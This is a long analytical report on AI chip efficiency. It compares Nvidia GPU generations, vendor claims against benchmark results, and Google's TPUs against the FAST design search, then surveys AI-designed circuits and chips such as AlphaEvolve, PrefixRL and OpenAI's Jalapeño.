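32 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 3 (process) × 2 (sparsity) × 2 (die size) = 4,800

The measured ratio of peak speeds is about 5,000. Since the H100, FP4 has doubled the contribution of number formats and a second die has doubled the silicon, while the newer process has added only a factor of 1.2. Dally's talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) puts the process gain from 28 nm to 4 nm at a factor of 3. This is less than the sevenfold gain the node names might suggest, because those names no longer match the size of features on the chip. The spacing of the metal wires shrank by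 a factor of slightly less than three.

These are gains in speed. Dally puts the gain in efficiency at 1,250 times, which means that power per GPU quadrupled. Adjusted for power in the same way, the thousandfold gain up to the H100 was roughly 400 times in performance per watt. Dally's breakdown of the gain into factors is approximate. Without the second die, which adds both speed and power use, the factors multiply to 2,400, almost twice the stated gain in efficiency.

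On a multiplicative scale, the manufacturing process accounts for only about 13% of the gain that Dally counts from the K20X onward, compared with the 40% that Google's engineers estimated for the step from TPU v3 to TPU v4. This is partly because the starting chips were different. The K20X was a graphics and scientific chip with no matrix hardware, while TPU v3 already had 16-bit formats and large multiplier arrays, so Google had already made the largest gains that Dally counts.

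Nvidia has already cut instruction overhead on its current GPUs to about 11%, so eliminating it completely would save little more. Its Rubin GPU has no number format shorter than FP4. Rubin also replaces the old form of sparsity with a circuit that compresses data adaptively, which Nvidia says raises the chip's effective speed to as much as 50 quadrillion operations per second. Dally still expects another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better number formats, better use of sparsity and less movement of data.

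### Vendor claims and benchmark results

Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300s. MLPerf results suggest a much smaller gain. On the language model DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia lists 1,183,327 tokens per second for 72 Rubin GPUs and 2,705,130 for 288 B300s. Each Rubin GPU therefore processes 16,435 tokens per second, 1.75 times the B300's 9,393. Rubin's thermal design power (TDP) is 1.3 to 1.6 times the B300's, so its throughput per watt of TDP is 1.1 to 1.4 times as high.

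The two results come from different conditions. Nvidia obtained the 30-fold gain on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, at 160 tokens per second per user. The test, AgentX, replays coding-agent sessions, in which the stored context grows with every step.

Fast responses require small batches, which lower total throughput. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from the newest MLPerf tests. With 1,536 requests at once, a Vera Rubin system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 161 per user, but its total throughput fell 98% to 804. An older system that can barely reach 160 tokens per second per user will have almost no throughput at that speed, so the ratio between the new system's throughput and the old one's can be very large there, though it would be much smaller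 at a slower speed.

The MLPerf comparison may understate Rubin's advantage because Rubin's software is new. Nvidia reports that the GB300 NVL72 became up to 2.7 times as fast on DeepSeek-R1 within six months on the same hardware. That is more than the 1.75-fold gain from moving to Rubin.

Dally's 2023 talk shows the H100 running MLPerf's training tests up to 6.7 times as fast as the first A100 results, but software improvements had already made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both figures apply to the same network, the new chip accounts for a 2.7-fold gain. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that the GB300 NVL72 trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 NVL72, which has the same number of GPUs but uses B200s.

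| Step | Peak BF16 speed per TDP watt | Benchmark speed per chip | Benchmark speed per TDP watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100, training | 1.8× | up to 2.7× | up to 1.5× |
| B200 to B300, training | 0.9× | up to 1.6× | up to 1.4× |
| B300 to Rubin, inference | 1.0–1.2× | 1.75× | 1.1–1.4× |

The speeds in the table are measured, but the last column relies on TDP instead of measured power.

### What packaging adds

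Some of the largest recent gains come from joining dies within a package, placing memory beside the processor, and connecting packages within a rack. A single chip's peak speed reflects little of these gains.

The B200 consists of two dies, each the largest that lithography machines can print at once, joined by a link that carries 10 terabytes per second. Software treats the pair as one GPU. Dally says Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting them as one. As with the TPU 8i Max, doubling the silicon does little to improve performance per watt, although it avoids some communication over slower links.

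More and faster memory can speed up a chip in practice without adding arithmetic capacity. The H200 uses the same processor die as the H100, so its peak arithmetic speed is the same, but it has more and faster stacked memory (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM). It runs the language model Llama 70B up to 1.9 times as fast, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. Memory usually limits text generation, so faster memory speeds it up, and more memory allows larger batches.

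The links between packages have improved too. Nvidia (2024) lists NVLink speeds of 600 gigabytes per second per GPU for the A100, 900 for the H100 and 1,800 for Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. Rubin has 3,600. The number of GPUs that can be connected at NVLink speed also rose, from eight in a typical server to 72 in an NVL72 rack.

This matters for mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their weights among hundreds of small networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. The experts are spread over many chips, so the chips have to exchange data at every layer with experts. With 72 chips in a group, each chip holds fewer experts and has more memory left for users' contexts. It also receives tokens from more users for each expert it holds, so it can use each weight for more tokens after fetching it.

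Nvidia sells the B300 both in servers of eight and in racks of 72, so the two systems can be compared using the same GPU. InferenceX, an independent benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, measured both on GLM 5.3, a model with 744 billion weights. At 148 tokens per second per user, the B300 produced 9,932 tokens per second in a server and 16,193 in a rack, or 1.6 times as many. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* shows that, on the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, moving from servers to racks cut the cost per million tokens from $0.04 to $0.01. Both costs are rounded to the nearest cent, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.3 to 9.

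*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index from the research group Epoch AI that counts memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index rates a B300 in a rack at about 25 times an H100 on agentic workloads, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. Using racks instead of servers of eight accounts for about 1.9 of the 25. The 25 is modelled, but published tests are consistent with it. In a benchmark covered by Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, the GB300 rack supported 61,400 simultaneous agents per megawatt, about 24 times the H200's 2,600.

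Part of such a ratio reflects how badly the model fits the older machine. Nvidia says a GB300 rack outperforms an H200 server by up to 15 times per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits each, Kimi K3's weights need 1.4 terabytes, more than the 1.1 terabytes of HBM in a server with eight H200s. They must therefore be split across servers, and the links between servers are much slower than those within one. EfficientNet's poor fit with TPU v3 was a milder example of this problem.

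Chip-level figures also leave out the power used by the rest of the server. Dally's 2023 slides put a server with eight H100s at 11.3 kilowatts, but the GPUs' thermal design power (TDP) adds up to 5.6 kilowatts. The other half goes to processors, switches, fans and other parts, so doubling the efficiency of the GPUs alone would cut the server's power by about a quarter for the same workload.

Equipment outside the processor can also raise throughput. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius gave one B300 server extra flash storage to hold the context of 512 coding sessions. Without the extra storage, the server ran out of room and spent 60% of its prompt-processing work recalculating context it had already processed. Adding the storage let the same GPUs produce 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. A single-chip design search like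 FAST can't find gains of this kind.

### Ironwood against the B200 and B300

Google's Ironwood is about as fast per chip as Nvidia's B200 and B300, but costs less per token. SemiAnalysis' tests used Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, in FP8 on all three chips. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The costs are SemiAnalysis' estimates of the total cost of ownership for a company that buys the chips. The table's hourly costs and its speeds at 100 tokens per second are calculated from SemiAnalysis' published ratios.

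| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per chip-hour | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| **At 20 tokens per second per user** | | | |
| Tokens per second per chip | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| **At 100 tokens per second per user** | | | |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,860 | 2,170 | 2,270 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

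At the slower setting, Ironwood is 5% faster than either GPU and delivers 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200 and almost twice as many as the B300. At the faster setting, it is 14% slower than the B200 and 18% slower than the B300, but it still delivers the most tokens per dollar because an hour on a B200 costs 43% more than an hour on Ironwood, and an hour on a B300 costs 87% more.

The ranking by performance per dollar thus depends on prices as well as engineering. SemiAnalysis estimates that Ironwood costs Google itself $1.03 an hour, which raises the chip's advantage over the B200 from 1.5 to nearly 1.8 times with no change to its design. Performance per dollar doesn't measure which design is more efficient, and the tests did not measure power.

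The B300 does poorly here because the test uses FP8, in which it is no faster than the B200. Buyers pay for its higher FP4 speed and larger memory. Ironwood can't calculate in FP4, and SemiAnalysis says Nvidia's GPUs keep the lead when they use that format, though the model's answers get somewhat worse.

The comparison also favours Ironwood because its users waited longer for the first token and the GPUs were in small servers. At the slower setting, the average wait was 5.4 seconds on Ironwood, 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. A GB300 rack that uses separate chips to read prompts and write answers had an advantage of about 30% per dollar over Ironwood at medium response times, even when Ironwood was priced at Google's internal cost. Google's software for outside customers could not yet divide the work this way.

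### Other custom chips and the yearly trend

Companies that design their own accelerators often compare them with a GPU instead of with their previous chip. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't measure the gain between generations.

Meta's MTIA has a peak efficiency of up to 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100 (Rahman 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). This 1.5-fold difference shows how much energy a narrower design can save at one point in time, but it doesn't measure how fast Meta's chips improve. The B200 improved on the H100 by about the same factor, so one GPU generation was enough to match MTIA's lead.

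The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports a 3.1-fold increase in MLPerf speed for AMD's new architecture over the company's earlier chip. Like most such figures, this one leaves out power use. AMD's chips are drawing more power, and Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki list 1,600 watts for the MI400X, so the gain per watt is probably smaller than the gain in speed.

Rahman's article gives the broadest estimate across companies, finding that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs has historically risen by 40% a year, or doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's 2026 overview, *AI energy use*, still gives roughly 40%. The estimate draws on Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*, a database of more than 180 accelerators. Its figures come mainly from manufacturers' datasheets, so the trend describes peak specifications, not the energy that real workloads use.

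The rate depends on which chips count as leading and on the number format. In the six years from the A100 to Rubin, the efficiency of Nvidia's chips rose 14% to 19% a year in BF16 and 64% to 71% a year with the smallest formats. Epoch AI's figure of 40% a year lies between the two and would have made chips 7.5 times as efficient over that period. Part of the historical trend may also be a one-time gain from adding matrix hardware. Epoch AI finds that speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 36% a year before the extra gains from such hardware.

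Related estimates give some idea of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year for chips bought between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The efficiency of the leading AI supercomputers, including their networks and other equipment, has risen about 34% a year, and the rate for Google's training TPUs was about 40%. Over a two-year generation, annual gains of 34% to 40% compound to 1.8 to 2.0 times.

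## Is a searched design worth a hardware generation?

A searched design is probably worth less than a hardware generation. In simulation, FAST's shared design for five networks has 2.4 times the Perf/TDP of TPU v3, while an average TPU generation brings a gain of 2.0 to 2.3 times, depending on the number format. But the FAST figure holds the process node fixed, while the TPU figure includes new processes, memory and formats. With allowances for what the simulation leaves out, FAST's gain is probably nearer 1.4 times, which is about as much as design alone contributed to TPU v4.

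Without those allowances, the search looks better than Google's own design work. The engineers' estimate implies that design contributed a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 to TPU v4's 2.7-fold gain, but the true factor may be smaller. *Defying Moore*, an article on specialised chips made with older processes, estimates that a circuit needs 2.1 times less power at 7 nm than at 16 nm, which agrees with FAST's die-shrunk TPU v3 needing half its power budget. Dividing the 2.7-fold gain by 2.1 leaves a factor of only 1.3 for design. That is probably a little low, because some of the measured power goes to HBM, which doesn't benefit from the processor's new node.

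A design gain of 2.4 times on the same process node is not implausible. TPU v4 and Nvidia's A100 are both 7 nm chips from 2020. Jouppi and colleagues found that TPU v4 trained BERT 1.15 times as fast as the A100, which drew 1.93 times as much power. On ResNet, TPU v4 was 1.67 times as fast and the A100 drew 1.33 times as much power. On both benchmarks, TPU v4 had 2.2 times the performance per watt of the A100. However, the A100 is a more general chip than TPU v4, whereas FAST's baseline was already specialised.

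### The share that came from software

In simulation, FAST's schedules and fusion made TPU v3's existing hardware layout 1.7 times as fast. A gain that Google could get by updating software doesn't require a new chip, so the comparison should exclude it.

It is unclear how much of the 2.4 to attribute to software, because Zhang and colleagues plot two averages, one over all 13 workloads and one over the five that the shared design serves, and don't say which one is 1.7. If 1.7 is the average over the five, the hardware's share of the 2.4 is a factor of 1.4. If 1.7 is the average over all 13, the software gain on the five is probably smaller, because eight of the 13 are EfficientNets, which had the most to gain from better schedules. The hardware's share would then be larger than 1.4. It would also be larger if TPU v3 could not run some of the schedules without changes to its circuits.

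Rescheduling increases speed by a factor of 1.7 without changing the hardware or its TDP, so Perf/TDP increases by the same factor.

### How well simulators predict real chips

Simulators' estimates are usually within about 10% of the actual figures for existing hardware. *ZigZag* (2020), *DNN-Chip Predictor* (2020), *AutoDNNchip* (2020) and *Sparseloop* (2022) each present a model for estimating the speed or energy of accelerators and check it against existing hardware.

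| Model | Compared with | Error |
|---|---|---|
| *ZigZag* | Measurements of manufactured chips | Within 7.5% |
| *ZigZag* | A complete RTL design | Up to 6% in energy, 9% in use of the multipliers |
| *DNN-Chip Predictor* | Eyeriss, a research chip | 11% in speed |
| *AutoDNNchip* | An Edge TPU, a small Nvidia GPU and an FPGA | Up to 9.2% in energy, over 15 networks |
| *Sparseloop* | Published results for a matrix unit that skips zeros | 7.6% on average in delay |
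| FAST's simulator | TPU v3 | 8.2% on average in speed |

These tests are easier than predicting a new design. DNN-Chip Predictor used energy values measured on Eyeriss itself, and AutoDNNchip took its values from real devices or from detailed circuit designs. Nobody has such measurements for a chip a search has just proposed.

Estimation errors can be larger on an unfamiliar layout. *Automatic Generation of Fast and Accurate Performance Models* (2024) tested Timeloop, the scheduling program inside FAST, on the open-source Gemmini accelerator. Timeloop's estimates were far from the true timings because it could not represent how Gemmini separates memory access from calculation. Its total for EfficientNet was close only because overestimates for some layers cancelled underestimates for others. *DOSA* uses a neural network to correct this kind of error on Gemmini, but the network must be trained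 on data from the real hardware design.

For a comparison between chips, the error in the predicted gain matters more than the error in either chip's speed. *Defying Moore* gives a rare test of this, using a simple model to predict the speedup from Nvidia's V100 to its A100:

| Network | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.0× | 1.7× |
| SSD-ResNet34 (object detection) | 2.1× | 1.8× |
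| BERT | 2.3× | 2.1× |
| DLRM (recommendation) | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| RNN-T (speech recognition) | 2.4× | 2.2× |
| UNET (medical images) | 2.1× | 2.1× |

The model's predictions of the gain were never too low, and on average they were 16% too high. The model is much cruder than FAST's simulator, so FAST's error may be smaller.

A search also tends to pick designs that the simulator overrates, because it keeps whichever one scores highest. In an extreme case, suppose that 5,000 designs are equally good and the simulator's errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 8%. The winner would then look about 30% better than it was. Similar designs share most of their errors, so the effect on FAST should be much smaller.

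### Power, workloads and missing functions

TPU v4's gain is based on measured power, while FAST's is based on TDP. Using TDP favors a design that keeps its multipliers busier than TPU v3 does. In Google's production applications, TPU v3 drew between 175 and 262 watts. If it ran near the bottom of that range and the searched design ran near its own maximum, Perf/TDP could overstate the electricity saving by a factor of up to 1.5 (262 ÷ 175). The overstatement should be small on networks that TPU v3 runs well.

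The shared design's average gain of 2.4 times depends less on the choice of networks than the specialised designs' average of 3.7 does. Specialised designs for the five networks it serves average 2.8, or 2.6 without EfficientNet-B7. If the shared design's gain fell by the same proportion, it would still be 2.2 times. Designs also transfer fairly well between the networks in the study. FAST-Large came from a search on B7, but it gains 2.39 times on long BERT inputs, compared with 2.70 for a design specialised for them.

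FAST-Large would generate text less efficiently than the die-shrunk TPU v3 when running a large language model whose weights don't fit on the chip, if memory bandwidth limits the model's speed. FAST-Large has only 0.6 times as much external memory bandwidth per watt of TDP. FAST-Small would do better, with 1.7 times TPU v3's bandwidth per watt.

FAST's designs also leave out hardware that TPU v3 needs for training and for working in large groups. For example, the SparseCores in the next generation, TPU v4, look up entries in large tables and use about 5% of the chip's area and 5% of its power. The area and power used by the links between chips and by other support for training are harder to estimate.

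In a large group, chips also spend time exchanging data. If a training job spends 20% of its time on communication, chips that calculate 2.4 times as fast would make the job only 1.9 times as fast, unless the network improved too. Google improved both the chips and the network for TPU v4. A supercomputer of 4,096 TPU v4s is nearly ten times as fast as one of 1,024 TPU v3s, and half of the eight production applications scale well to about 3,000 chips. The TPU v4 machine's optical switches let it route around failed parts, and account for less than 5% of its cost and less than 3% of its power. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, by engineers at Google, notes that earlier TPU papers focused on single-chip performance, and proposes a measure of useful work across the whole fleet. A design search that scores one chip at a time can't find gains across the fleet.

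Communication hardly matters when a model fits on one chip and only answers requests, so the following table includes no deduction for it.

| Correction to FAST's 2.4× | Divide by | Plausible range | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that TPU v3 could also use | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.7 | 1.8× |
| Simulator error | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.7× |
| Running power instead of TDP | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1.5× |
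| Missing functions | 1.1 | 1.05 to 1.2 | 1.4× |

The divisors are judgements, and the one for missing functions is close to a guess. If every divisor were at the small end of its range, a gain of 2.3 times would remain. If every divisor were at the large end, the searched design would be less efficient than TPU v3. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so a range of 1.0 to 2.0 times is more realistic.

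### The 128 MB memory

FAST-Large, a simulated design, can be compared directly with a real chip on one feature, shared on-chip memory. The search gave it 128 MiB, the same amount Google's architects had already chosen for TPU v4, which Google put into service in 2020, before the first FAST paper appeared.

The large memory helped much more in FAST's simulator than on real TPU v4s. In the simulator, increasing it from 16 MB to its full size raised FAST-Large's Perf/TDP by a factor of 1.9 on EfficientNet-B7, 2.0 on long BERT inputs and 1.3 on ResNet-50, or 1.7 on average. On real TPU v4s, switching the memory on raised speed by a factor of 1.18 and performance per watt by 1.24. These figures imply that it also cut power by about 5%, so most of the 22% drop in average power from TPU v3 to TPU v4 must have come from other changes.

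| | FAST-Large | TPU v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Simulated | Measured |
| Main on-chip memory left after the change | 16 MB | 32 MiB |
| External memory bandwidth | 448 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| Operations per byte needed to reach peak | 292 | 229 |
| Workload | Three trained networks | Eight production applications |
| Value of the large memory | 1.3× to 2.0× in Perf/TDP | 1.24× in performance per watt |

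FAST-Large depends more on the memory than TPU v4 does because the rest of its design, including its low external bandwidth, was built around having that memory. TPU v4 has far more bandwidth.

The workloads also differ. FAST's integer program plans the use of the memory for one trained network at a time, while Google's applications represent training jobs, which have to keep results that FAST's designs can discard. Even so, the memory doubled the speed of one of Google's networks, a gain as large as any in FAST's simulation.

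Simulator error may explain part of the gap, but the differences between the tests could explain all of it. The simulated test overstates the memory's value, because an architect who had to do without a large memory would rebalance the rest of the chip and lose much less than half of its efficiency. The search did this with FAST-Small, which matches FAST-Large's Perf/TDP on B7 with only 8 MiB of shared memory. For an already balanced chip with a broad workload, 1.2 times is the better estimate of the gain from a large memory.

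### Whether the gains add up

A searched design can also use a better process node, and the gains from the search and the process multiply. By FAST's figures, the five-network design would have about 4.8 times the Perf/TDP of the real 16 nm TPU v3, with a factor of 2.4 from the design and its software and a factor of 2 from the new process.

Gains from search and from human design are more likely to overlap. Google added a large on-chip memory to TPU v4, so a search that started from TPU v4 could not gain from adding it again. If the improvements FAST found include all those the architects made in TPU v4, the searched design's advantage over TPU v4 on the same node would be 2.4 divided by TPU v4's own design gain. With a design gain of 1.3 to 1.8, the advantage would be 1.3 to 1.8 times before any corrections. Using the corrected figure of 1.4 instead of 2.4 leaves little or no advantage.

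The overlap is not complete. FAST-Large's small 32 × 32 arrays give a gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times in the simulator, but Google kept 128 × 128 arrays in TPU v4. The architects may have missed an opportunity, or they may have deliberately chosen large arrays for a broader workload. Jouppi and colleagues point out that a 128-wide array uses each input 128 times after fetching it, whereas the A100's 4 × 4 units use it four times and so need more memory accesses. Large arrays also suit the big matrix multiplications of language models, which made up a growing share of Google's work.

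Zhang and colleagues did not compare their designs with TPU v4, so the size of the overlap is unknown. In Sharan and colleagues' study, the language-model agent's design for matrix multiplication was only 6% faster than a simulated H200. That fits the idea that search yields smaller gains when the existing chip already suits the work.

### The accelerator wall

If each improvement is available only once, design gains should shrink as a type of chip matures. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tested this by separating design gains from transistor gains in four kinds of chip. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how much a chip's speed and efficiency should improve from its process node, size, clock rate and power limit alone. Whatever remained they credited to design, including software and algorithms:

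design gain = total gain ÷ gain expected from the chip's physical properties

| Chips | Total gain | Design gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chips, speed per area | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video decoders, energy efficiency | up to 34× | below 1× for the best chips |
| GPUs in five tests on three games, energy efficiency | 4.7× to 7.5× | 1.0× to 1.5× |
| Image networks on FPGAs, speed | about 9× and 24× | up to 6× |

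Neural networks were the exception because researchers were still finding better ways to run them, such as rearranging convolutions to need fewer multiplications. But the fastest neural-network designs did not have the highest design gains, because they also used more of the FPGA's resources. In a post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff write more generally that "optimization gains are non-recurring."

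A simplified version of Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method suggests that TPU v4's speed gain over TPU v3 came from its transistors. TPU v4 has 2.2 times as many transistors and a clock 1.1 times as fast, so it should have been about 2.5 times as fast overall. It was measured at 2.1 times as fast, which gives a design gain of 0.9. Fuchs and Wentzlaff saw the same pattern in GPUs, where the first designs on a new node usually made poorer use of it than later ones. TPU v4's design improvements show up in its power use instead.

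Their forecast is less well supported than their historical analysis. They treated 5 nm as the last process node, but Nvidia's Rubin already uses 3 nm. They also had only four years of data on neural networks, all from FPGAs, and none of their four case studies covered data-centre AI chips. *Defying Moore* likewise objects that the study "lacks concrete treatment for deep learning", and argues that design can now matter more than manufacturing.

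The argument starts from the limits of a new process. Moving a chip of fixed size from 12 nm to 3 nm could make its arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, but the article assumes that external memory would stay the same speed. Suppose a language model spends 64% of its time limited by arithmetic, 26% by memory bandwidth and 10% by delays. If the delays improve 2.6 times, which is the square root of the gain in density, the total speedup is:

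1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

After the move, the memory-limited part takes up about three-quarters of the remaining time. Real hardware generations usually bring faster memory too, so 2.9 times is an estimate for the process alone.

The article models Galileo, a 12 nm accelerator without some of a GPU's general-purpose hardware, to show what design could add. One version is 2.5 times as fast as the 7 nm A100 on inference and 2.2 times as fast on training, with 7 and 6 times the power efficiency. A larger version is 1.4 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 on inference and 1.1 times as fast on training, with 3.8 and 3.0 times the power efficiency.

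The efficiency figures are hard to accept as they stand. The smaller Galileo has a TDP of 200 watts and the A100 it is compared with has 250, so its Perf/TDP advantage is 3.1 times on inference and 2.8 times on training. The larger version has the same TDP as the H100, and its advantage is only 1.4 times on inference and 1.1 times on training. The comparison also sets Galileo's modelled speed against the GPUs' published results, so if the model overestimates speed, it inflates Galileo's advantage. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by simulating both chips. TPU v4, a specialised chip that Google actually built, had 2.2 times the A100's performance per watt on the same 7 nm process.

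The article still makes a good case that a specialised chip can beat a GPU by as much as a hardware generation. It doesn't show that designers can repeat such a gain on a chip that is already specialised, which is what the accelerator wall concerns.

### Likely sizes after correction

The table shows the same reasoning for each main result. The likely sizes are estimates, and their ranges are not statistical confidence intervals.

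| Result | Reported gain | Likely gain | Reasons for the change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST, one design for five networks | 2.4× | 1.4× (1.0× to 2.0×) | Some gain came from software; simulator error; TDP instead of running power; no training or links between chips | High: nobody has measured a chip |
| FAST, one design per network | 3.7× | 2× (1.4× to 3×) | The same, with a larger power correction for EfficientNets | High: depends on a workload with many EfficientNets |
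| FAST-Large's 128 MiB memory | 1.3× to 2.0× | 1.2× | TPU v4 measurements; a chip without the memory would have a different balance | Moderate: one network gained 2× |
| TPU v3 to v4, whole generation | 2.7× | 2.7× | None needed: measured on production applications | Low, but excludes large language models and host power |
| TPU v3 to v4, design only | 1.6× to 1.8× | 1.5× (1.3× to 2.0×) | Two estimates of the process gain leave less for design | Moderate: no die-shrunk TPU v3 exists to measure |
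| Average TPU generation | 2.3× | 2.0× to 2.2× | The higher figure counts the move to FP8; the lower ones use BF16 peaks or measurements | Moderate: steps range from 1.1× to nearly 4× |
| Galileo over the A100 | 6× to 7× | 2× to 3× | Ratio of TDPs; modelled chip against a real one; TPU v4's measured lead of 2.2× | High: nobody has measured a chip |

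## Which searched or AI-designed hardware has shipped?

Companies have put AI-designed circuits and layouts into chips that now run in data centres, but there seems to be no public record of a product whose overall architecture came from a design search. The disclosed gains from these circuits and layouts are small compared with those between hardware generations, and outsiders can check very few of them. Search has had larger effects on software for existing chips.

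### Overall architecture

FAST would be the most likely source of a searched product, because Google employed most of its authors and designs its own TPUs, but there seems to be no public evidence that Google used it to set the parameters of a TPU. There seems to be none for the Edge TPU searches by Zhou, Dong and colleagues or for the later searches by AI agents either. Companies rarely explain how they chose the size of an array or a memory, so a searched architecture could be in use without outsiders knowing.

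Li and Jouppi came closest to confirming that search influenced shipped hardware when they wrote in 2022 that a search program had "enabled design enhancements to future TPUs". The program searched for neural networks that run fast on existing chips, not for new chips. The search exposed bottlenecks in the TPU architectures from v2 to v4i, and Google's engineers presumably decided what to change. Li and Jouppi don't say which TPU benefited or by how much.

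No public account seems to credit AI with choosing the architecture of any of the four systems in the TPU 8 family, the latest candidate for a searched architecture. Vahdat counts four new TPU systems in a single year, a pace that raises the question of whether AI helped. Reuse explains part of that pace, since TPU 8tx keeps the architecture of TPU 8t and TPU 8i Max is a doubled TPU 8i.

Redwood, an accelerator from the start-up behind the Frostbite CPU, comes closer to a complete AI design. In August 2026, Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and verified Redwood in under two weeks and had written its low-level software. But two human architects wrote the architectural specification, so people still made the choices that a search like FAST automates. Redwood runs on an FPGA, so its circuits work in real hardware, but no factory has made the chip. The company says in its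 press release that Redwood outperforms Nvidia's Jetson, a line of small computers for robots and similar devices.

Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up that wants AI to design the chips that run AI, does not appear to have announced a finished chip, but it has the strongest links to earlier work on chip design. The AlphaChip team, whose layout program appears below, founded the company, and its first large funding round valued it at $4 billion, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, also co-wrote the FAST paper. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* presents a general-purpose version of the language model behind its design platform. The model scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests agentic coding and doesn't measure the quality of the chips the platform produces.

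### Circuits

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, made the best-known AI change to a TPU circuit. It keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to rewrite the better ones, and scores each new version automatically. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe giving it an arithmetic circuit from the TPU's matrix unit, written in Verilog, a common language for RTL. Engineers had already optimised this circuit heavily, and the task was to reduce its area and power without changing its results. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits. The TPU's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an "upcoming" TPU.

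Suppose a circuit multiplies two unsigned 8-bit numbers and stores the product in 20 bits. The largest possible product is 255 × 255 = 65,025, which fits in 16 bits, so the other four bits are always zero and therefore unnecessary. Removing them saves a fifth of the storage without changing any answer.

Google did not report how much area or power AlphaEvolve saved. AlphaEvolve may have saved none on the finished chip, because synthesis tools, which turn RTL into logic gates, independently found the same improvement. Novikov and colleagues present the result as evidence that a language model can improve RTL at an early stage, not that AlphaEvolve produced a better TPU.

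It is also unclear whether this TPU has shipped. Google described it as "upcoming" when it published the AlphaEvolve results in May 2025, a month after announcing Ironwood, so it was probably a member of the TPU 8 family. Google Cloud still listed the first two TPU 8 chips as coming soon in November 2026. The chip could also be Ironwood, which was not yet on sale when Google published the results. In that case, customers are already using the circuit.

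Nvidia provides a clearer example of AI-designed circuits that have shipped. Its PrefixRL program uses reinforcement learning to design adders and similar circuits. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that a 64-bit PrefixRL adder took up 25% less area than one from standard tools. Nvidia says its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, contain nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits.

AMD's next flagship GPU may become another example. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports that OpenAI's models helped AMD improve the design by 14% in PPA (power, performance and area), and that the work condensed a year of development into less than five months. Companies combine the three quantities in different ways, so a PPA figure doesn't translate directly into performance per watt. If the measure multiplies them and all three improved equally,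 each improved by about 4.5%. Even if the whole gain went into performance per watt, the improvement would be 1.14-fold, far below the 2-fold gain of a typical generation.

### OpenAI's chip with Broadcom

OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip, in June 2026. It is the most prominent accelerator that a company credits partly to its own language models. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for training. OpenAI led the architecture and Broadcom turned it into a chip, according to *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Richard Ho, who heads OpenAI's hardware work, spent nearly nine years at Google, where he was a senior engineering director for TPUs.

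Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the most specific account of what the models did. According to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), engineers gave the models components that people had already optimised, and the models used large amounts of computing power to search for better parameters. Brockman said this made the components significantly smaller and took weeks off the schedule, but that human designers could have found the same improvements with more time. The models were therefore searching within parts of a design that people had already outlined. In *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, Shilov (2026) found it unclear how much AI had helped to define the chip as a whole.

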